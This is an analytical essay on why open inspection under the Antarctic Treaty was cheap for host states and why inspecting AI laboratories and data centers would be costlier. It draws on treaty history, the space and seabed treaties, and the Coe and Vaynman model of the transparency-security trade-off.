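# Why intrusive inspection was cheap in Antarctica and is costly at AI laboratories and data centers

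## What do the treaties let inspectors do, and what would AI inspection involve?

In an on-site inspection, a state sends people to check that another state is keeping a treaty. The state whose site they visit is the host state, and the state that sends them (in some treaties an international body) is the inspecting state. Most inspection rights come with conditions, such as a list of permitted sites, a quota of visits or a period of warning. The Antarctic Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed in 1959, has almost none, and states still use its inspection clause. In recent years researchers have begun to work out how states could check compliance with an agreement about artificial intelligence (AI), and the methods they propose include visits to the places where companies train AI models. An important difference may be that these places, unlike Antarctic stations,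 are full of things their owners do not want a rival to see.

### Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) was signed by twelve states and came into force in June 1961. It covers the area south of 60°S. Article I reserves that area for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, although military personnel may go there to support science or other peaceful work. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article VII lets the parties check compliance.

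Only the "consultative parties" may inspect. These are the original twelve, plus any state that joined later and does substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 58 parties in April 2026, of which 29 were consultative, so half had no right to inspect. Each consultative party picks observers from among its own nationals and sends their names to the others, and Article VII creates no neutral inspectorate. Under Article VIII, observers are subject only to their home state's jurisdiction for what they do on duty, so a host cannot prosecute them for how they inspect.

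Once appointed, an observer has "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica. This covers all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload cargo or people. Consultative parties may also fly over any area at any time. The article does not require observers to explain a visit, and it sets no limit on the number of visits and no exception for locked rooms. This can be called anytime access, meaning a right to inspect any place without a waiting period or the host's consent to the particular visit. The observers' reports go to all the consultative parties.

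Article VII also requires each party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions, the stations its nationals occupy, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. An inspecting state should therefore know roughly what it will find and where. In practice the notices are patchy. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written by former State Department official William Muntean for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed their annual report in every one of the ten years up to 2023. The parties were still urging one another to do better in May 2026, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

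Inspectors don't have to give the host notice, but they tend to give a little. Before Muntean led an American inspection in 2020, the United States sent the other parties the names of the team in December 2019, but not its destinations. It then notified three stations (one South Korean, one Italian, one Chinese) about 36 hours before the team reached the first of them. CSIS describes such notice as a customary courtesy that reduces disruption and the risk of a transport emergency. All three stations let the team into every part of the site. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) reports that another American team made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in January 2026.

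### The Moon and the ocean floor

Two later treaties that the same rivals joined also cover remote places, but grant weaker inspection rights than the Antarctic Treaty. Article XII of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) lets representatives of other parties visit stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit, on a basis of reciprocity. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and take precautions to ensure safety and avoid interfering with the facility's normal operations.

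The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Article III lets each party observe what others do there, as long as it does not interfere. If it still has doubts, it must consult the state responsible. Inspecting the suspicious object more closely ordinarily requires the parties to agree on further procedures, and a party can turn to the UN Security Council as a last resort.

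### What stands in an AI training facility

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, explains that such a model passes data through layers of simple connected units. The weights are the strengths of the connections, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. During training, an algorithm feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This computation is called a training run. When it ends, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

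The computing takes place in a data center, which looks from the outside like a warehouse with an unusually large electricity supply. Inside are racks of specialized chips and the cooling that keeps them from overheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A leading model needs thousands of chips. A fast network joins them, because chips that share a training run must constantly exchange intermediate results. Running a finished model for users puts much less traffic on the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors might use this difference to tell training from running a finished model.

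An AI laboratory is the organization that designs an AI model, including its researchers, code, and records of which experiments worked. It may own its data centers or rent space in someone else's, and a single data center may serve many unrelated customers. Inspectors would have to visit a data center to count chips, but they would learn more about what the researchers have discovered at the laboratory.

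Which buildings inspectors need to visit depends on what an agreement restricts. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI progress comes from computing power, data and better algorithms. A halt that covered only one of these could fail as the others advanced. Inspectors would check chips under a limit on computing, and people and code under a limit on research. Scher's catalog of 28 ways to check a limit on research includes whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of the code that trains the models.

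### Rules that an AI agreement might contain

No such treaty exists for AI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have drafted one, write that the political will for it is absent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring the data that flows in and out of a data center, describes AI treaties as a possibility, perhaps modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty or on START, the American–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. Still, the existing drafts and proposals are enough to show what inspectors might have to check.

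One simple rule would require states to declare their large training runs, and another would cap the size of a run. Such rules usually rely on what *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the draft would allow.

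A third rule would forbid undeclared sites. Under the same draft, no one may keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together outside a monitored facility. This cap would slow a secret violation. The size of a run is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the run's length in seconds. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the practical rate, ten thousand H100s would reach the forbidden threshold in a little over two days. Sixteen would need about four years, though they could cross the lower threshold in about two weeks.

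Inspectors would have to do very different things to check these rules. To confirm a declared stock of chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit the data center, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none leave. They think states could start on this at once, given access. Confirming that the same chips did not take part in a forbidden run is harder, since a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing. One idea is for the data center to keep a register of everything its chips do, and for a verifier to re-run a sample of the entries and compare the results. This requires some access to the computation itself, so Scher and Thiergart want the re-runs done in a data center that all parties trust not to leak what it handles, which they call "a tall order".

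### Money, interference and secrets

When people call an inspection regime cheap or costly they can mean several things, and Antarctica is cheap in only some of them.

Antarctic inspections are expensive. CSIS calls travel to the region "remarkably expensive", and an inspecting state needs ships or aircraft and people who can spare weeks for the trip. When a working group asked about obstacles to inspection, France named the cost of logistics as a hurdle for some countries, according to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017). States have therefore inspected rather little. There are around 80 stations, by the count in CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*, and the parties carried out 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024, about one a year,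 though many covered several sites. Australia's 2020 visit to Russia's Molodezhnaya station was the first inspection on the ground there since 1983, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. Data centers are much easier to reach, and the expense of inspecting them would be in staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something states could deploy now, but adds that it takes a great deal of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

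Inspection can interfere with the host's work, which the space and seabed treaties both explicitly guard against. At an Antarctic station, it takes some hours of the staff's time and may postpone an experiment. Interference could cost more in a data center, because an inspector who needs the machines to stop is idling very expensive equipment. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million at the 2025 price. But a host can plan for an interruption, and an agreement could compensate the host for it.

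The exposure of secrets is harder to remedy, because an inspector cannot unlearn how something works, even if that knowledge has nothing to do with whether the host complies. In Antarctica, this risk was small. The parties had already agreed in Article III to exchange their scientific results and make them freely available as far as was feasible, so much of what a station produced was never meant to be secret. Some risk remained because stations also house satellite and telecommunications equipment with possible military uses. At an AI site, the valuable information is in the racks and on the screens that an inspector would want to examine. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor an agreement, list the leaking of sensitive information through verification among its drawbacks. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out commercial and sovereignty frictions.

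Antarctic inspection was "cheap" in the sense that the host revealed few secrets by admitting inspectors, however much the inspectors had spent to get there.

Open access in Antarctica may be a general precedent, or it may have worked only because there was little to see. Herman Phleger, who led the American negotiators in 1959, told the Senate that the inspection clause would give "practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection", and his government hoped to use it in later treaties with Moscow on nuclear testing and disarmament. The U.S. State Department has since called Article VII "precedent-setting in international diplomacy". If the precedent is general, negotiators of an AI agreement could ask for anytime access to data centers and point to six decades in which rivals tolerated it. If it depended on there being little to see, those decades are weak evidence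 for how rivals would treat inspection of a data center that holds model weights, and the better guide is the record of inspectors who asked to enter sites whose owners had something to hide.

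## Why did rival states accept open inspection in Antarctica, but less of it in space and on the seabed?

By early 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases in Antarctica and was setting up a sixth. Only the United States was doing more there, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). Both countries had come for the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide research program that ran through 1957 and 1958, and the CIA expected the Soviets to stay afterwards. Seven other states (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) claimed parts of the continent. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognized none, but each reserved the right to make one later. American officials therefore had to decide how to deal with a rival they could not order to leave.

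### The negotiations of 1958 and 1959

The American military wanted to keep the Soviets out of any joint arrangement in Antarctica. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records that in January of that year Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that the United States lives up to its agreements "whereas the Soviets do not". Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge of Antarctic policy, answered that an international arrangement would give Washington a better chance to observe the Soviets, who would probably keep their bases either way. Daniels therefore saw inspection as a way to get information the United States would otherwise lack.

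The argument reached President Eisenhower in March, at a meeting of the National Security Council (1958). John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, said he had first sided with the Chiefs but changed his mind because other countries would not support excluding Moscow and he saw no way to push the Soviets out without force. He thought a demilitarized continent would satisfy American interests. Dulles said everyone agreed that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes soon, but he was thinking about the next twenty years or more, and he compared it to Alaska, which had looked worthless when the United States bought it. Burke doubted that bases in Antarctica were feasible at all. Donald Quarles, speaking for the Defense Department, warned against any agreement that the United States could not enforce, and Eisenhower predicted "a very tough inspection problem", but the council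 adopted Dulles's policy.

In May 1958 Eisenhower invited eleven other governments, including the Soviet Union's, to negotiate a treaty. The record of Soviet views on inspection is short and somewhat inconsistent. The two countries had exchanged observers without trouble during the International Geophysical Year, but in January 1959 Moscow turned down an American offer to exchange observers with the American Antarctic expedition, after first indicating that it would probably accept. *Observers in Antarctic* (The Press, 1959) reported that nobody knew the reason.

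By the end of April, however, Daniels and a Soviet diplomat, Yuri Filippov, had agreed that the treaty might drop any limit on the number of observers. On May 11 the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch to go through the remaining differences. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) covers inspection in two or three sentences, ending with Menshikov's remark that he does not foresee any major difficulties with it. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which other states could join and how to settle disputes.

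The Soviets objected more to military personnel than to inspection. The United States relied on its Navy to supply its stations and wanted the treaty to allow military personnel and equipment for peaceful work. The Soviets resisted this for a long time, according to The Press's editorial *Antarctic Treaty* (1960). At the lunch, Daniels argued that inspection was another reason to allow military personnel, since they could serve on inspection teams, and Menshikov did not disagree. All of this comes from the American side, and it shows that Moscow raised few objections to inspectors, but not why.

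When the final conference opened in October 1959, the American delegates had instructions not to sign a treaty without inspection. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed six provisions without which the United States would not join, including "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica". The paper treats inspection as a way for Americans to see what others were doing, and doesn't discuss what foreigners might see at American stations. It asks the delegates to press for leaving the high seas out of the treaty, which would keep foreign observers off naval ships on passage. Under the final text, observers can board ships only where they load and unload. A CIA record from July 1959 shows that a Navy captain representing the Joint Chiefs sat in the group that helped prepare these papers, so the military had a chance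 to object.

The treaty then needed the Senate's approval, and it met opposition there in 1960. According to the Press's editorial, critics feared that the Soviets would use the treaty's permission for military personnel to evade its ban on warlike activity, and that inspectors would see too little.

### Was there really so little to hide?

A CIA estimate from February 1958 supports the idea that the continent was nearly empty of military secrets. The agency had no evidence of Soviet military interest in Antarctica beyond the possible military value of the scientific data. It knew of no submarine activity and thought the Soviets were unlikely to test missiles or base aircraft there. When the treaty was signed in December 1959, TIME magazine also said that the absence of military bases had made agreement simpler. Antarctica had some fifty scientific outposts, mostly on the coast.

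But the data had military value. In November 1958 a CIA draft, *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position*, said the Soviets were withholding their most useful results, including sea charts, echo soundings, radar photographs, large-scale maps and gravity measurements. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and a missile that flies thousands of kilometers without correction will drift if its designers have the variations wrong. The draft noted that a world gravity survey would be useful for American guided missiles, and it warned that the imbalance in data could have "undesirable long-range military implications". It proposed that any future treaty require a complete exchange of scientific results.

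The treaty included a duty to share results as far as was feasible. This duty is better understood as part of the reason there was little to hide than as a separate reason why inspection worked. If an observer at a Soviet station saw a table of gravity readings, the host lost only information it had already agreed to share.

Historians have offered other explanations for the treaty, which can be true alongside this one. Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that neither bloc much wanted to arm Antarctica, but each wanted to deny it to the other, giving the continent what Beck calls "a negative strategic utility". American newspapers were imagining Soviet launch pads there, and *The New York Times* warned in October 1959 of "a kind of Antarctic Albania". Beck concedes that military experts might have called such talk ignorant, given the range of missiles and submarines at the time.

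The wish to deny the continent to a rival explains very well why each side wanted to inspect, but explains less well why each agreed to be inspected. States often want to look inside a rival's installations while keeping their own closed, and both superpowers behaved that way elsewhere. In Antarctica neither planned a military base, so each had little to hide. Each therefore gave up little by admitting observers, and gained some assurance that the other was not building a base.

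The freeze on territorial claims mattered most to the seven claimants. The treaty provides that nothing a state does while it is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Without that clause, a foreigner who walked into an Argentine station without asking would in effect be denying that the land was Argentine. Argentina, Britain and Chile all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, and RAND's *Arctic Governance Is in Trouble. The Antarctic Could Be Next* (2022) traces the treaty to threats of legal action among the three in the 1950s. John Heap, a long-serving British official whom Beck quotes, thought that a "fear of chaos" over claims had driven the negotiators, who gained little from the treaty but stood to lose much without it. *Pax Antarctica*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly argues that the freeze lets the parties gain without losing what they think is important.

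This helps explain why there was a treaty that seven states protective of their territorial claims could sign. It does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union opened their stations to each other, because neither had a claim to protect. Three of the four active Soviet IGY bases stood on land that Australia claimed, according to TIME's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, and the Soviet Union ignored that claim.

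A more serious alternative to the "little to hide" explanation is that Antarctic inspections did not take place on home territory. No Soviet or American station stood on soil that its government regarded as its own, and observers did not have to cross the Soviet Union or the United States to reach one. A government might object to foreign inspectors at home on grounds of sovereignty, even where there was nothing to see. But states also keep most of their secrets at home, so the two explanations usually predict the same thing. Separating them requires places that belonged to nobody and did contain secrets, and orbit and the deep seabed come close.

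Luck may also have played a part. Vasily Kuznetsov, who led the Soviet delegation, credited "favourable conditions", and Beck lists among them the scientific cooperation of the IGY, progress in the nuclear test talks at Geneva and Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Beck also thinks it fortunate that the treaty was signed about five months before the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. That is probably right about the signing, but luck can't fully explain the inspection clause, because both superpowers confirmed the right of open inspection after the U-2 affair, while they were quarrelling over espionage. The Press's editorial identified only Britain as having ratified the treaty by June 1960, and every signatory had to ratify it before it could come into force, which it did a year later.

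### Secret papers on Navy ships

In October 1961, four months after the Antarctic Treaty took effect, the crew of a U.S. Navy ship bound for Antarctica asked what to do with the ship's secrets if a foreign observer came aboard. The question went to George Owen's office at the State Department, which handled Antarctic affairs. Owen drafted an answer for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs* (1961).

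The Navy had already limited the cryptographic equipment and materials carried by ships on Operation Deep Freeze, the annual supply expedition. They now carried only what an observer could see without harm, or with harm that the Navy could undo, presumably by changing the codes. Other classified papers were harder to deal with because some had to stay on board. The USS *Arneb*, which had received instructions about reduced allowances of cryptographic materials, reported that it was carrying other papers "of all classifications" and would continue to do so unless told otherwise.

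The Navy wanted the State Department to interpret the treaty in a way that protected these papers, and Owen proposed a three-part position. The right of inspection would not let observers read documents, only examine them as far as necessary "to ascertain that they are papers". American personnel would stop observers from going further with anything marked Secret or Confidential. American ships and stations would also keep only the "essential minimum" of classified documents.

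This may never have become policy. Owen asked the disarmament agency whether it agreed or had other views, and the U.S. State Department's *Index* to its published documents from these years lists nothing else on the classified materials issue. The Navy, however, had already reduced its cryptographic material.

Antarctica held few secrets, partly because there was no military reason to keep many there and partly because, as the memorandum shows, at least one government removed some before the inspectors arrived. The host also tried to distinguish between entering a room and reading what was in it, although the treaty's words "complete freedom of access" make no such distinction. Any distinction that protected American papers from Soviet observers would also protect Soviet papers from American ones. Owen accepted this, and called the case one of the first instances in the development of "inspection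 law".

The secret papers were easy to move because a supply ship can do its job without a full set of codes, and a research station needs almost none. The same approach would not work at sites that cannot function without their secrets.

### The first inspections

States first used the inspection right on an ally. New Zealand, Australia and Britain inspected American stations in 1963, according to The Press' *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966). Argentina followed in 1965 and 1966. The United States sent its own observers in January 1964, apparently after much preparation. The State Department's index lists papers on planning, what observers should look for, and consultations with Moscow about inspection.

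The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* lists two groups of American inspectors. One visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations. The other took an interpreter and visited French, New Zealand and Soviet stations. The second group included Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency until 1963, and Victor Scheffer, a marine mammal biologist. Inspecting five friendly countries along with the Soviet Union may have made the visits look less like an accusation.

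At the end of 1966, The Press reported that, according to American officials, all twelve signatories were keeping to the letter and spirit of the Antarctic Treaty. The officials said inspectors had found no irregularities "and none were expected". The United States had just appointed nine new observers, including a specialist in missile and rocket design, two officials who dealt with the Soviet Union, a parasitologist and an expert on bird conservation.

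The visits stayed friendly. Scully led the sixth American inspection in 1980, only weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and describes it in *Inspection of non-U.S. stations In Antarctica*. A team of five flew by helicopter from an icebreaker to six stations in six days, including a Polish and a Soviet station on the same day. Hosts received the team "with warmth and hospitality", and the team found no violations.

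These visits are good evidence that rivals will tolerate inspectors in Antarctica even when relations are bad, but weaker evidence that inspection there would catch cheating. The teams stayed only for hours, at stations where they expected to find nothing. A determined host could have kept a good deal in a locked drawer, as Owen had proposed Americans should be free to do.

### Three inspections a year or seven

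Musto found in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) that American officials at first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated case, but several of those involved quickly saw uses for it elsewhere. In a statement quoted by TIME, the Soviet embassy also called the treaty "a good example for adopting similar decisions in respect to other regions". Meanwhile, the two governments were trying to agree at Geneva on inspections inside their own countries, and making no progress.

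The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect most underground explosions, but they could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of some suspicious tremors. In 1960 it asked for about twenty visits a year to the Soviet Union, and by early 1963 it had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962 and would not go higher. The two sides also had not agreed on how large an area a team could search or who would belong to it, and Moscow refused to discuss such details until they agreed on the number of visits.

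The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, which required visits to verify, and it provided for no inspections. Five months later, American observers inspected Soviet stations in Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty, which set no limit on how often they could come.

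Soviet leaders said that inspection on their territory would serve as a cover for espionage. They had some reason to worry, since a team travelling to a remote tremor could learn about roads, radars and missile sites unrelated to nuclear testing, and the Soviet Union protected its missiles partly by keeping their locations secret. But the comparison with Antarctica can't prove that secrets made the difference, because too many other things differed as well. The tremors were on home territory, and people in both capitals wanted to go on testing underground, so some of them may have been glad of a dispute about numbers.

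Still, Khrushchev did offer two or three visits. If sovereignty had been the real obstacle, one foreign team should have been as unacceptable as seven. Haggling over the number suggests that the Soviet government saw some harm in each visit but thought a few might be worth accepting.

### Stations on the Moon, satellites in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows a cleaner comparison because the same states agreed to different inspection rules for the Moon and for orbit. No state may claim territory in either place, and the treaty bans nuclear weapons in both, so there was something to check in each. The treaty lets other parties visit stations on the Moon but gives no one the right to examine a satellite.

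The negotiators knew the Antarctic precedent. The American draft of June 1966 would have opened stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies "at all times" to representatives of other states active there. The Soviet draft allowed visits only on a reciprocal basis and at an agreed time. The final text kept reciprocity but required only advance notice, not agreement on the time. Neither government proposed inspecting the inside of satellites.

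In 1967 both governments could agree to open future stations on the Moon to inspection because they had nothing there to protect. Nobody had yet landed a person there. In orbit, however, both were already flying satellites that photographed the other's territory. An inspector who examined a reconnaissance satellite closely could learn how small an object its camera could make out, and so what the inspector's own side needed to hide and what it could safely leave in the open. The satellite's owner would lose that secrecy even if the satellite carried no weapon.

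This fits the "little to hide" explanation well, and it counts against the idea that states will accept inspectors anywhere outside their own borders. The main reason for caution about that explanation is that inspecting satellites was impractical. In 1966, bringing an inspector alongside another state's satellite would have been extremely hard, and opening the satellite could have wrecked it. Even two governments with no secrets in orbit might have left inspection out and relied on tracking satellites from the ground.

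### The seabed drafts of 1969

Washington had more to hide on the seabed. The Soviet Union proposed the first draft treaty in March 1969. It would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone and opened all installations there to inspection on the basis of reciprocity, much as on the Moon. The American draft, two months later, would have banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It would have let states observe installations from outside without interfering, but not enter them.

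American officials said openly that one reason they refused the wider ban was that they needed equipment on the seabed to detect submarines. Since the 1950s the U.S. Navy had been laying lines of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, to follow Soviet submarines across the ocean. The officials gave other reasons on inspection, arguing that the Moon was a poor model because nobody had claims there, while many states already had rights and economic interests on the seabed.

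That argument has some force, but the hydrophones very likely played some part. They would have been legal under the American draft, but a right of entry would have let Soviet inspectors examine them, reasonably enough, since no one can be sure what a sealed object on the ocean floor contains without getting close to it. The Soviet Navy could then have learned where the lines ran and perhaps how faint a sound they could detect. A co-located secret, meaning sensitive information that is unrelated to the treaty but lies where inspectors must look, is a problem even for a host that is keeping all its promises.

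In October 1969 the two governments presented a joint draft that adopted the American position on both points. Smaller states complained that only the superpowers could observe anything at such depths. Later revisions strengthened the consultation procedure and allowed a state to ask others for help, but closer inspection of a suspicious object still required agreement between the parties concerned.

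The seabed is the most useful of these comparisons for testing the explanation. There the Soviet Union asked for open installations, while the United States, which had demanded inspection in Antarctica and at Geneva, preferred observation from a distance. This makes Moscow's reluctance to host inspectors in the test-ban talks harder to attribute to the habits of a closed society. Each government seems to have offered access freely where it had little to lose. The Soviet position may have been partly for show, since it is easy to offer access to installations one doesn't have, but the explanation would predict that too.

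The deep ocean is also difficult to visit, so practical obstacles and secrets were again both reasons to accept less inspection. But practical obstacles don't explain the whole pattern, because Antarctica was difficult to visit too, and there the parties agreed to an unlimited right of inspection and left each state to decide how often it could afford to use it.

### Satellite dishes on the ice

States have since gained more to hide in Antarctica. In its February 1958 estimate, the CIA mentioned that the region might be valuable for monitoring satellites, including reconnaissance satellites. Many satellites that photograph the Earth pass close to both poles on each orbit, so a dish in Antarctica can download their data far more often than a dish near the equator can. The United States has a ground station of this kind at McMurdo, and Norway has one at its Troll station.

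These dishes can serve both civilian and military purposes. In 2023 analysts at CSIS warned about the satellite ground station planned for Qinling, a Chinese base then under construction on Inexpressible Island. They thought it could collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, and data from rockets launched at a new Australian space center. China says the base is for scientific research. The American team led by William Muntean visited the site in 2020, four years before Qinling opened.

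An inspection team, such as the American one that visited Chinese and Russian stations in January 2026, can record how large an antenna is, where it points, and what the staff say it is for. Establishing whose signals it received last month is much harder, because that information is in the station's data. Article VII opens "equipment" to inspection, which arguably covers a computer and its records. But an American observer's demand to read a Chinese log would be awkward if the United States held to the position Owen drafted in 1961.

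The treaty also leaves unclear what would count as a violation, since it bans military activity but lets the military support science. A station can use the same dish to download ice measurements and track a foreign rocket. Geological work raises similar doubts. RAND notes that Russia has been accused of looking for oil, gas and rare earth minerals in and around Antarctica. A survey ship's instruments record much the same data whether the purpose is research or drilling.

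Hosts have kept admitting inspectors to stations with this equipment, perhaps because a visitor on foot learns so little from it. Any commercial satellite can photograph a large white dome on an ice sheet, so hosts have no need to hide it. They might want to protect the data passing through it, but no Antarctic inspection is known to have tested whether a host would give inspectors access to that data.

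## What makes an inspection costly to the state that admits it?

In Antarctica, on the Moon and on the seabed, governments mostly offered access where they had little to lose by it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a mathematical model around a similar idea in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could save much of this by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would give them anyway, and Coe and Vaynman wanted to explain why they seldom do. A state that isn't cheating can prove it by letting the other side inspect, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. Something must also make states unwilling to allow inspection.

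Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector who can see whether the host is cheating can usually see other things too, some of which would be useful in a war. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### How the model works

The model has two states in a dispute, for example over territory. The host may secretly build new weapons, and the inspecting state tries to find out whether it does. In each period, the inspecting state either takes costly action against the host, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms program of its own, or offers a settlement. If it makes an offer, the host decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the terms. A host that accepts then decides whether to invest in weapons, which costs a little and has a small chance of success. The inspecting state may learn of the investment at the start of the next period, and is more likely to do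 so if the host is open.

If the inspecting state takes the costly action, or the host rejects the offer, the game ends in a conflict, which can mean a war or an arms race. The host does best in a conflict if it already has the new weapons. If it doesn't have them, it does at least as well by having stayed closed to inspectors as by having let them in, because inspectors may have found targets or recruited spies.

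If the two states make no deal, the host stays closed and invests in weapons, and the inspecting state tolerates this, uses force, or builds weapons of its own. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that the host stays closed to avoid being weaker in a conflict, not to conceal its weapons program, since both sides know it will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though American officials mistakenly treated it as such in Iraq's case before the 2003 war.

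In a deal, the host promises not to arm, and the inspecting state offers better terms in return. If either side catches the other breaking the deal, it stops cooperating. Some deals, which Coe and Vaynman call closed, need no inspectors because the inspecting state can rely on spies and national technical means (its own satellites and other sensors). In an open deal, the host also cooperates with the monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors.

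### The floor and the ceiling

An open deal has to meet two conditions. In simpler letters than Coe and Vaynman use, the first is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The right-hand side measures the host's temptation to cheat. W is what the host can expect once it has the new weapons, and P is what it gets if the inspecting state catches and punishes it. λ is the chance that one period's investment succeeds, and k is the cost of that investment. δ is slightly below 1, so future gains count for less than present ones.

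The left-hand side is what the host risks by cheating. S is the surplus from the deal, the value left over after each side receives what it would get if the deal broke down. The host loses its reward if its program succeeds, which everyone then notices (probability λ), or if the program fails to produce weapons in that period but inspectors detect it (probability τ(1 − λ), where τ is the chance that monitoring detects an investment). If τ is too low, the host gains by cheating, so the deal needs a minimum level of monitoring, or floor.

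The second condition is:

1 + δE − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is what the inspecting state can expect from a conflict that it starts while the host is open. N is what the host can expect if there is no deal. The terms from −k onwards are what the host could get by openly shutting out the inspectors and then arming. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided by the time either breaks the deal. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. Each side must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by breaking it, and the two shares can't add up to more than that total value.

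More access tends to raise E. Past some point, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack than by keeping the agreement. The host can foresee this, so it refuses that much access. The ceiling is the highest level of access at which the inspecting state would still do at least as well by keeping the agreement.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the second condition. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that everything in dispute is worth 10, and let W be 6, N be 4, and λ and k both be 0.1. The condition then holds as long as E is no higher than about 5.9. If the inspecting state could expect 5 from a conflict with a closed host, inspections can improve its prospects by about 0.9 before the deal fails.

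An open deal exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspectors learn nothing that would help in a conflict, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The host can grant more access until cheating would be detected quickly enough. This holds even if the host could build a decisive weapon fast and the inspecting state could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would see the program start and would respond at least as quickly as it would have without the deal.

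The proof depends on the assumption that enough access makes detection certain. Coe and Vaynman give the example of access to any place at any time without notice or delay, which is nearly what Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty provides. The assumption is reasonable for a military base on an ice sheet but less safe for AI, because inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

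### Why co-located secrets lower the ceiling

Secrets kept at an inspected site make each additional look more useful to the inspecting state, so E rises faster and reaches its limit at a lower level of access. They do not change how much access inspectors need to catch a cheat. If there are enough secrets, E reaches its limit before inspectors have that access.

The number of secrets near the inspected activity depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing the explosive material for bombs would send inspectors to reactors and enrichment plants, which are few, large and slow to produce it. A ban only on making the material into weapons might require inspectors to search many military bases, because a small team can make the weapons quickly and pass the work off as testing of ordinary explosives. The second ban would therefore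 require closer inspection at sites that hold more secrets.

An open society may also have less to lose from inspection, because inspectors learn less that is new in a country with a free press and privately owned sites than in one where the army owns the sites and the government conceals the state of the economy. This advantage is probably smaller for AI, because American AI companies keep their model weights and many of their methods secret, even though the press can write freely about the companies.

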